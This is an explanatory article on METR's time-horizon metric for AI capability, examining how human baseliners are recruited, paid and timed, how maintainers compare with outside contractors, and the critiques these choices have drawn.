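# Whose working time sets the length of a task in AI capability measurement

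## What does it mean to give a task a length in human time?

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. Evaluators assign each task in a test a length, which is the working time a person needs to complete it. They then calculate the length at which the AI would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. An AI with a time horizon of one hour has roughly even odds on a task that takes a person one hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended it in November 2026 with tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

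### A scale that outlasts single benchmarks

Evaluators usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and count its successes. Developers improve their systems until scores approach 100%, or the ceiling set by errors in the benchmark, and after that the scores no longer show which system is better. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, add that benchmark designers often pick tasks on which current models do badly compared with people, which biases the comparison. There was also no general way to put models of very different ability on one scale, such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. David Rein, a co-author, recalls in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that researchers compared the easy benchmarks of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 by rough judgement,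 and wanted a single vertical axis for both.

Exam scores also gave a confusing picture of how useful AI systems were. METR observed in its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that AI systems of the time outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's explanation was that AI agents (systems that take actions on a computer as well as producing text) have more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any one step. If that is right, the length of a task should predict failure where its intellectual difficulty does not.

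The idea of rating AI against time-limited people is older than METR's paper. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) argued against treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single threshold. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and short articles, and a one-month AGI at writing large software applications or founding a startup. Ngo specified experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or coding means little. The definition doesn't limit the AI's computing time, and Ngo said in the discussion under the post that the AI may take any amount of time.

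Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the proposal, and Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra with similar concepts in 2020. They made the proposal measurable by testing whether the AI completes a task to a set standard, rather than whether it outperforms experts. They also restricted the tasks to software and research work, and they caution that a one-month horizon on such tasks would not by itself make an AI a one-month AGI in Ngo's sense.

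### From timed attempts to a horizon

The original test had 170 tasks from three suites. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about 3 seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks lasting one minute to 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a Python script that does it. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, one of which is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the numerical codes it uses for words, are in scrambled order. A program scores every attempt.

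A task in this sense has to be one coherent unit of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the problems and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system cannot be divided this way, because each repair exposes a new fault.

METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt tasks while being timed. Each timed attempt, successful or not, is a baseline. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two baseliners finish in 40 and 90 minutes, the task length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 65. Some people take several times as long as others, and the geometric mean keeps one slow finisher from dominating the result. RE-Bench instead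 gave baseliners a fixed time of eight hours and told them to score as high as they could, so METR set the task length at eight hours and used the average human score as the pass mark.

Next the AI attempts each task about eight times (METR's current practice is six), with the same instructions and tools as the baseliners. Each run counts as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to task length:

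p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the AI completes the task, t is the task length, h is the AI's horizon, and the slope β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t = h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. Evaluators know t and observe the successes and failures, and they use logistic regression to find the h and β that best fit those observations. Kwa and colleagues also give each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that near-duplicates count less.

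With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which makes an example easy to follow. Suppose an AI attempts three tasks, eight times each:

| Task length t | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The curve that fits these results has h = 60 minutes and β ≈ 0.79. For the shortest task, t/h is 1/4, and 1/4 to the power 0.79 is about 1/3, so p = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, as observed. The curve also gives horizons at stricter levels of reliability. This AI would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon is a sixth of its 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

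Human time predicted model success well. In the March 2025 data, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks under 4 minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about 4 hours. Across all models, the logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. The scale also covered the range its designers wanted, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

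Tenfold increases in task length vary in how much difficulty they add, although the formula treats them as equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's later suite of 228 tasks with a method that lets the size of these steps vary. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

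### How to read a horizon

o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks of more than four hours and will have failed at some much shorter ones. A horizon is therefore not the longest task an AI can do, although the introduction to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it that way. The summary then describes the method correctly.

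Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task near its horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

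The formula does not include the AI's running time, so a run that succeeds in five minutes counts the same as one that succeeds in fifty. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can work unattended for that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each run does have a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process, and a tight limit could turn a success into a failure.

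### Whoever supplies t sets the scale

METR's formula adapts item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests. In the standard version, the analyst estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from the same set of answers, so a question that most people get wrong counts as hard. Kwa and colleagues replace the estimated difficulty with log t, which comes from people alone. This lets them state an AI's ability in minutes and calculate its horizon without reference to other AIs. Nguyen and Fithian consider this anchoring to an outside scale the key idea of the method, and point to the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier case.

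An AI's performance therefore can't correct a task length. A two-hour task remains a two-hour task even if every AI completes it easily. If the people who supply the times all worked at half the speed, every t would double. The AI's successes and failures would stay the same, so the curve would fit only if h doubled too, because log 2h − log 2t equals log h − log t. The AI in the example would then have a horizon of 120 minutes instead of 60.

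A uniform change of this kind does not affect the rate of progress, because the doubling time (the time in which the horizon of the best AI systems doubles) depends only on the ratio between horizons. An uneven change alters that rate. Suppose slower people need 60, 120 and 240 minutes for the three tasks in the example, so they take longer on the shorter tasks but not on the longest. Suppose also that an early AI succeeds half the time on the shortest task, and an AI released two years later succeeds half the time on the longest. On the original times, the horizon has grown from 15 to 240 minutes, which is four doublings, or one every six months. On the slower people's times, it has grown from 60 to 240 minutes, which is two doublings, or one a year.

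The value of t therefore depends a good deal on who does the task. Rein gives the example of a short script to process a data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30. METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise rather than people picked at random, who would not be doing such work in the first place. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, worried that this compresses the scale, because for people who know how, multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes. Rein replied that this is partly intentional. Other benchmarks already measure how much expertise a problem demands, and METR wants to factor expertise out and get closer to the number of actions a task requires.

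Expertise in a field is different from familiarity with a particular project. In 2023, a reader of Ngo's post argued that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many string-theory questions in one second, but only because of intuitions built up over years. The reader suggested that the human in the comparison should start out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. Ngo thought one would have to cherry-pick questions that rely on such intuitions, but they are hard to avoid in ordinary software work. Kwa and colleagues use the word "context" for what experienced insiders know about a project that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer, who works regularly on a code repository and decides what goes into it, may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation would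 prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its tasks to need little context, and its baseliners have little. It therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not someone who already knows the project.

Evaluators must also decide whether to time people doing a task or have someone estimate how long it would take. The original test relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks, and by Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The formula treats both the same way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's analysis treats each t as precisely known, whether it rests on several attempts, on very few, or on none that succeeded.

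Some people do not finish the task. If a third baseliner had given up on the 60-minute task above after three hours, that would be a censored attempt, which shows only that this person needed more than three hours. METR leaves such attempts out, so its measured times are successful-only times. Rein defends this by arguing that people fail for many reasons that have little to do with the task, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool, whereas a success shows that someone can do the work in the recorded time. But some failures do reflect the difficulty of the task, and leaving those out makes t too short. Kwa and colleagues accept that this biases task lengths downwards, most of all on the longest tasks, and leads them to understate what the AI can do.

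## Who is timed, and under what conditions?

METR wants a task's length to represent the working time of a new hire or contractor who has the required background knowledge and knows the main tools, but has never seen the task, codebase or research question.

METR chose a prepared newcomer for two reasons. First, an AI model is in a similar position, because it has probably memorised much of a field's background knowledge but its training data is unlikely to cover the particular task. A newcomer's time should therefore be a good predictor of whether the AI succeeds. Second, the choice makes a horizon easy to interpret, since most people have some idea of what a new contractor can do in ten minutes, four hours or a week.

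The people METR actually times fit this description only roughly, and the three suites in the original test follow different rules.

### Contractors on the HCAST tasks

HCAST supplied nearly all the tasks between one minute and eight hours long, so its rules matter most. METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, with the software engineers having more than the others, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

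The HCAST paper (Rein and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026, in the AI publication Transformer), reports that METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had worked in their field for over three years or had a degree from a leading university. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each.

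METR staff matched people to tasks by hand, aiming to give each person work in their own field. But as Witkin notes, the HCAST paper acknowledges that some tasks were "only loosely aligned" with the expertise of the person attempting them, which would tend to make the recorded times too long.

Matching people to tasks by hand could also distort the scale. If METR gives the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks will be shorter than the rest of the pool would need, while the times for easy tasks will be about right. Recent AI systems, the ones that succeed on long tasks, would then look weaker than they are, and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data to do so.

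Baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI agents, on an open-source platform called Vivaria. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and records their screens and audio to check for cheating. HCAST baseliners may not use AI tools, and METR discards attempts that break this rule. After this screening, Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts, out of about 460, to calculate task lengths from.

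METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, for up to eight hours per task, plus two possible bonuses. Witkin gives the terms:

- Anyone who completed the task received half their hourly rate, multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on it.
- The fastest person to complete it also received their full hourly rate, multiplied by the same average.

On a task that takes two hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would receive an extra $80 for succeeding and another $160 for being the fastest.

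### Different rules for the shortest and longest tasks

The SWAA tasks take a few seconds each, and METR's usual setup adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds to a recorded time. METR therefore used a purpose-built web app to time its own employees on SWAA. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person answered, so the time covers only reading the question and answering it.

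On multiple-choice questions, each person had one try, which ruled out random guessing. On fill-in-the-blank questions, people could keep trying until they were right or chose to skip. METR collected four baselines for each multiple-choice question and three for each of the others. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. The rate is high partly because METR had dropped five of its 71 draft questions after more than one person failed them.

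RE-Bench used the same pool of contractors and the same incentives as HCAST, but gave people a fixed eight hours instead of a target score. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

The eight hours are the time METR allowed, which may differ from the time a person needs to reach the pass mark. Some baseliners may have reached it well before the end. Others used the full eight hours and fell short, as some people must when the pass mark is an average. By contrast, an eight-hour rating for an HCAST task is based on the times of people who met the target.

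RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores, which would make the pass mark harder for an AI to reach.

How much AI helps people depends heavily on which tools they have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. The task closely resembles one of the seven in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

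This was a pilot on a single task, but it illustrates the problem with letting baseliners use AI. Their times and scores would depend on the models available at the time, so a task timed in 2024 would not be comparable with one timed in 2026. HCAST's ban on AI use avoids this problem.

### Where the time goes

METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore contain between two and a half and seven and a half minutes of actual work.

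Kwa and colleagues describe the time spent reading instructions as a fixed overhead, so it matters much less on longer tasks. Five minutes of reading is half of a ten-minute task and about 2% of a four-hour one. Reading instructions takes a person time but probably adds little to the difficulty for an AI, so short HCAST tasks are likely to be easier for an AI than their lengths suggest.

Subtracting the overhead would shorten short HCAST tasks considerably and leave the longest ones almost unchanged. This would lower the horizons of earlier AI systems, which can complete only the short tasks, more than those of recent systems, so progress would look faster. SWAA times already exclude time spent on the general instructions, so what the scale measures changes somewhere between its 30-second and one-minute tasks.

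The recordings showed that baseliners spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port or machine to another). METR means to time people who already know the tools, so the actual baseliners seem to have been slower than such people would be. Some of this looking up is normal, since working engineers do it too.

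### Objections to recruitment and pay

Witkin argues that these procedures make the task lengths nearly worthless, partly because of the sample. The 286 successful attempts average about three for each of the 97 HCAST tasks, and fewer than four even without the 21 tasks for which METR relied on estimates. The people who made the attempts came mainly from one professional network, and many attempted several tasks. Witkin concludes that METR cannot generalise from them to software engineers, let alone to "humans", the word METR often uses in its public summaries.

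Witkin is right about the word. METR's detailed descriptions are narrower, and specify skilled professionals who are new to the project. But METR's recruiting is a problem even for that group, because its employees' contacts may be faster or slower than other contractors. They could well be faster, since so many of them graduated from leading universities. That would make the task lengths too short, whereas Witkin's other objections imply that they are too long.

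Witkin objects to paying baseliners by the hour because they earn more if they work slowly. METR offered a speed bonus, but only one person per task could win it, so he thinks the average baseliner would still have earned more by taking longer. He adds that most full-time software engineers are salaried, so hourly pay doesn't resemble their normal working conditions.

Whether a baseliner could earn more by working slowly depended on what else they could do with the time. If the average for the task stays at two hours, the contractor on $80 an hour earns $240 for finishing in two hours and $320 for finishing in three, including the success bonus. With no other work available, the slower pace earns more, unless the contractor loses the $160 speed bonus by taking longer. But the faster pace earns $120 an hour and the slower one about $107, so a contractor who can start another task straight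 away earns more by working faster.

Kwa and colleagues report that the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early so they could move on to more profitable tasks. This suggests that other work was available, and it weakens Witkin's argument that hourly pay lengthened the times of those who succeeded. It doesn't refute it, because nobody timed comparable people under a different pay scheme.

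Witkin has better evidence that the times are too long for someone who knows the work well. He cites the recordings and METR's finding that maintainers of its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. METR also says on its current page that the task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because baseliners have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs.

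METR's defenders often argue that such errors affect every task alike, so they change the scale but not the rate of progress. Witkin replies that expertise probably saves little time on very short tasks and a great deal on long ones. If specialists supplied the times, the gap between long and short tasks would narrow, and AI progress would look slower. This is plausible, but removing the overhead in the recordings would have the opposite effect, because it would shrink the short tasks most.

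METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but in January 2026 it published a note in which one of the time-horizon paper's main authors responded to "various criticisms" without naming Witkin. The author accepts that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than the baseliners, but thinks that choosing whom to time involved judgement and that consistency mattered most.

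The author also accepts that METR has few baselines per task, but argues that this does little harm to the overall result. When the team multiplied the task lengths by random errors as large as the spread between baseliners, the results hardly changed. This answers the complaint about small samples well, because random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks. It doesn't address errors that all the baseliners share, and Witkin suspects that hourly pay and narrow recruitment cause such errors. The author doesn't discuss pay or recruitment in the note.

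Witkin also criticises the test for using unrealistic tasks and tasks with published solutions, although these points concern the AI's results rather than the human times. Replying to readers of Transformer, he said the graph of rising horizons should not change anyone's views at all. He accepted that it is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but thought the errors make it impossible to tell how much or how fast.

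Witkin's claim goes further than his evidence. The horizon of o3 is about 3,300 times that of GPT-2, which is nearly twelve doublings. If every long task were rated 18 times too long, the largest gap between contractors and maintainers, and every short task were rated correctly, between seven and eight doublings would remain. Errors in the human times could make progress look considerably faster than it was, but they could not account for most of it. Witkin's criticism is stronger against treating a single horizon as a measure of expert working time.

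### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR released a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and much longer ones were needed to test rapidly improving AI systems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the new suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, up from 170 tasks. METR also removed some flawed tasks, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the update.

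The update extended the scale but did not change whose working time it represents or how that time is measured. METR still describes its baseliners as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and still uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Witkin's objections therefore apply to the update as much as to the original.

METR already described the new suite as nearly saturated in its report covering December 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

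Longer tasks are also the hardest to time. Rein told AXRP that METR has fewer baselines for them because they require people with more specialised expertise, who cost more and fail more often. He recalled that the baselines for HCAST cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

Timing people on longer tasks would cost far more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the top HCAST rates, including all bonuses, the work would cost about $640,000 if every attempt succeeded. Each failed attempt would add to the cost without producing a time that METR's method can use.

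## How much faster are people who already know the codebase?

METR times newcomers, so its task lengths include the time they spend learning as they work. A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, in an appendix to the time-horizon paper, suggests how much time that can add. It compares outside baseliners with maintainers on real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The 5-to-18-fold gap that Witkin cites comes from this experiment and is based on only four pairs of times.

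### Five issues from METR's own code

Programmers record a bug or a wanted change as an "issue". Whoever solves it submits the new code as a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before merging it into the project. METR collected five recent issues that its staff had to solve anyway and that the AI models could not have seen in training. It split one issue that contained two unrelated jobs, making six tasks in total.

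The issues are about the software METR uses to analyse AI test results. Issue 1 is about a graph-drawing step that stops with an error because the folder for saving the picture does not exist. Issue 8 is about bootstrapping, a way to estimate uncertainty by recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. Apart from the title, its full text is "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer knows which weights this refers to and where the code does the resampling, while an outsider has to find out both.

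METR did not limit the experiment to issues that a program can check. Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would grade any pull request:

- 0 if the solution was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging
- 0.75 if it had small blemishes but was fit to merge
- 1 if it was fit to merge as it stood

METR also tried using contractors as graders, but they agreed with each other much less than maintainers did. The correlation between graders was 0.88 to 0.91 for maintainers and 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors.

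METR has times from both groups for four of the six tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Outside baseliner | Baseliner's grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

The other two tasks took maintainers 20 and 235 minutes, and METR has no outsider's time for either.

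These ratios are rough. Three of the maintainer times are exactly five minutes, which suggests rounding, and a small error in such a short time changes the ratio a lot. On Issue 1, the outsider took 27 times as long as the maintainer if the maintainer spent three minutes, but 12 times as long if the maintainer spent seven. The baseliner on the second part of Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

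The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the baseliner on Issue 8 spent 113 minutes on work that a maintainer would not merge. A full solution would have taken longer.

METR timed only one outsider per issue, but differences between individuals are unlikely to explain gaps this large. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical spread between METR's baseliners would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The smallest ratio in the table is more than twice that.

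It is much less clear whether the range applies elsewhere. All four pairs come from one repository, whose maintainers work at an organisation that hires for skill at this kind of work. METR's test tasks also need much less context, so dividing their lengths by 5 or 18 would not give the time an expert insider needs.

### A multiple or a fixed cost?

The four results look more alike as differences than as ratios. The outsiders took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, or about 80 minutes on average. Knowing the codebase may save a person an hour or so of finding their way around at the start, rather than make them 12 times faster at everything.

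The 20-minute issue, Issue 8, is a weak test of whether outsiders' extra time grows in proportion to the task or stays fixed. On the three five-minute issues, outsiders took about 16 times as long as maintainers, or 76 minutes longer. A 20-minute issue would take an outsider more than five hours if the multiple stayed the same, or 96 minutes if the extra time did. The baseliner on Issue 8 stopped after 113 minutes with only minor changes left to make, which is much closer to the second estimate.

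The two readings differ most on long tasks. The first part of Issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes. If outsiders need 12 times as long, the geometric mean of the four ratios, it would take them 47 hours. If they need 80 extra minutes, it would take them five and a quarter hours, a third longer than the maintainer.

Outsiders probably need more time to learn the code for longer tasks, because a job of several hours usually involves more of it than a five-minute repair. If the learning time were the same for every task, familiarity with a codebase would save the largest share of the time on short tasks, which would contradict Witkin's view that expertise matters most on long ones. Settling this would require timing outsiders on issues that take maintainers hours.

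### Where the outsiders' time went

Some of the baseliners' questions were about general tools and methods rather than METR's code, such as "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC (Data Version Control) is a public tool that runs the steps of a data analysis in order and tracks their results. The error message in Issue 1 comes from DVC, so someone who had used the tool elsewhere would have had a head start without having seen METR's repository.

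These baseliners were therefore not always the prepared newcomers that METR wants to time. Some were unfamiliar with the tools as well as the codebase, so the 5- to 18-fold difference overstates the effect of not knowing the codebase.

People who know a codebase also look for bugs differently. *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* (2025) found that developers who know the code well start by testing a specific guess about the cause of a bug. Developers unfamiliar with the code usually start by reading it to learn its structure, libraries and syntax. Even then, their guesses tend to be weak, so they may have to work backwards from the error message. An outsider who took 81 minutes on a repair as small as creating a missing folder could have spent most of that time on this kind of reading.

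Maintainers may also have done some of the work before the timing started. METR researcher Joel Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, points out that an expert may already know the solution to an issue and have little left to do but type it in. Issue 8 is a likely example. Whoever noticed that the bootstrapping did not reweight runs had already found the fault, while an outsider would first have to understand why this was a fault.

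The gap between contractors and maintainers was much smaller when they reviewed solutions instead of writing them. Contractors took an average of eight minutes to grade an attempt and maintainers took three and a half, a ratio of 2.3. A reviewer can see which files the author changed, whereas the person solving the issue has to find them. This fits the idea that most of the time insiders save comes from working out what to change faster. However, the contractors' grades were less consistent, so the two times are not for reviews of equal quality.

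### Issue 11 and the AI results

Kwa and colleagues gave the same six tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1, usually five times each. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the scores are still evidence about whose working time is the better guide to what an AI can do.

The models had some success on two tasks. On Issue 1, o1 averaged a grade of 0.875, Claude 0.45 and GPT-4o 0.35. On the second part of Issue 9, Claude had a perfect average, o1 averaged 0.85 and GPT-4o zero. On three of the other tasks, every attempt by every model received zero.

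The remaining task was Issue 11, which asks for simple comments in ten Python files. It was the easiest task for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes, but the outside baseliner needed 93 minutes. The models made 31 attempts in total, and none was fit to merge. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 attempts, which implies that one scored 0.25 and the rest scored 0.

Writing a comment is easy for someone who knows what a file is for and how it fits into the project. Outsiders and AI models both did worse than maintainers, but for different reasons. The outside baseliners had difficulty with the tools. The models consistently showed knowledge of the tools and techniques involved, and Kwa and colleagues think the models had difficulty with the larger context of a real codebase.

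Kwa and colleagues conclude that the AI results are reasonably consistent with the baseliners' times, and that the maintainers' times predict those results poorly. The table below is a rough check of this conclusion. It compares the models' average grades on the four tasks that both groups attempted with the success rates that the horizon formula predicts from each group's times. The predictions use each model's horizon on METR's main test and assume that each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which gives a slope β of about 0.86.

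| Model | Horizon | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from baseliner times | Actual average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The predictions from baseliner times are much closer for all three models. The baseliner times also put the tasks in the right order. The models' average grade was highest on the task that took baseliners 69 minutes, followed by those that took 81, 93 and 113. Four tasks would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

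The maintainer times are of little use for ranking the tasks, since three of the four are the same. The difference between 5 and 20 minutes may also mean little, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes within a range that includes both times.

But four tasks is a very small sample. The 31 attempts at Issue 11 are good evidence that these models could not do it, though they count as only one task. If o1 had solved Issue 11 every time, its average grade would have risen from 43% to 68%, about twice what the baseliner times predict.

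The comparison is also uneven because a program scores the tasks behind the horizons, whereas maintainers, who are stricter, graded these solutions. METR (2026) later measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. They would have merged only about half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for noise in their decisions, since they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had already merged.

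If human grading also halved the success rates in the internal experiment, the maintainer times would predict about 28% for GPT-4o, 38% for Claude and 40% for o1. The predictions for Claude and o1 are close to their actual grades of 36% and 43%. The baseliner times would predict 6%, 14% and 17%, which is closer only for GPT-4o. This correction is crude because the projects and most of the models were different, but it means that the models' poor results could reflect stricter grading as much as the length of the tasks. The experiment gives some support to using newcomers' times to predict AI success, but it cannot establish that they work better than maintainers' times.

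### Later studies with maintainers

METR has since worked with maintainers on a larger scale, but it has not timed outsiders on the same issues. In the review of 296 pull requests, it asked the maintainers to estimate how long they would need to write each solution themselves.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers worked on issues from projects they knew well. On average, they had five years of experience with the project and had contributed 1,500 changes to it. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, and the slowdown was greater on issues they were more familiar with. They also reported that the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about the project.

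The trial supports the view that context gave insiders an advantage over the AI of early 2025. Every participant was an insider, so the trial did not measure how large that advantage was in working time.

It is also out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, although METR considers its newer data unreliable. More developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI, and METR cannot measure time properly when someone runs several AI agents at once. The finding that AI models struggle with the context of a codebase may well be obsolete, but the figure of 5 to 18 times compares people with each other, so it does not become obsolete when AI improves.

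### Onboarding as a cost spread over many tasks

Samuel Albanie, commenting on METR's original results, attributed most of the gap between maintainers and contractors to onboarding, or learning how a project works. Maintainers have already spent a great deal of time on the code, its past problems and the discussions around it. That helps them with every new issue, but the time recorded for the issue doesn't include it. Contractors' recorded time includes all of their onboarding because they do it during the task. Albanie used a tenfold difference as a rule of thumb because the sample was so small, and noted that METR's selective hiring probably explains part of the difference.

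Suppose someone spends 40 hours learning a codebase, and this cuts the time for each later task from 90 minutes to 9. The person then saves 81 minutes per task, so after 30 tasks they have saved more time than they spent learning (2,400 minutes / 81 ≈ 29.6).

If the learning counts as part of the work, the average time per task over n tasks is 9 + 2,400/n minutes, or 249 minutes after 10 tasks, 89 after 30 and 33 after 100. The insider's nine minutes is an accurate measure of the time spent on one task, but it excludes the learning that made that speed possible.

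The example exaggerates how long an outsider needs because it assumes that every task goes to someone new. A contractor who solved 30 issues in the same repository would learn from each one and soon need less than 90 minutes per issue.

The 40 hours are only an illustration, but evidence on onboarding suggests that the figure is not excessive. In *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how programmers read unfamiliar code, fourteen participants said they would need hours to understand a new codebase and eight said days, although most participants were novices and some wanted only an overview. Kwa and colleagues say that junior software engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute anything of economic value. METR's baseliners spent about 80 extra minutes, presumably because they had to learn only enough to make one change.

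Albanie also predicts from the onboarding argument that AI agents' horizons will rise well above METR's trend. AI models can read far faster than people, but the agents in METR's tests do not receive the emails, chat threads, plans and records of earlier work that a new employee gradually absorbs. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". Companies keep much of it in forms meant for people, and sharing it raises security problems, but he expects economic incentives to overcome both obstacles. Agents would then gain most of the benefits of onboarding, which would help them with the many long and valuable tasks that depend on context.

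Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could manage a month-long task might acquire context as they do. Albanie expects AI to benefit from context much earlier, as soon as someone gives it the right documents.

Issue 11 is a problem for Albanie's argument, at least for the models of 2024. They had everything in the ten Python files and still could not write acceptable comments. More documents would not have helped unless the models could also work out which parts mattered. The later growth in horizons does not settle the question, because METR's test still consists of tasks that need little context, and Albanie accepts that his forecast does not apply to such tasks. A direct test would give a model the same issues twice, once with the project's records and once without.

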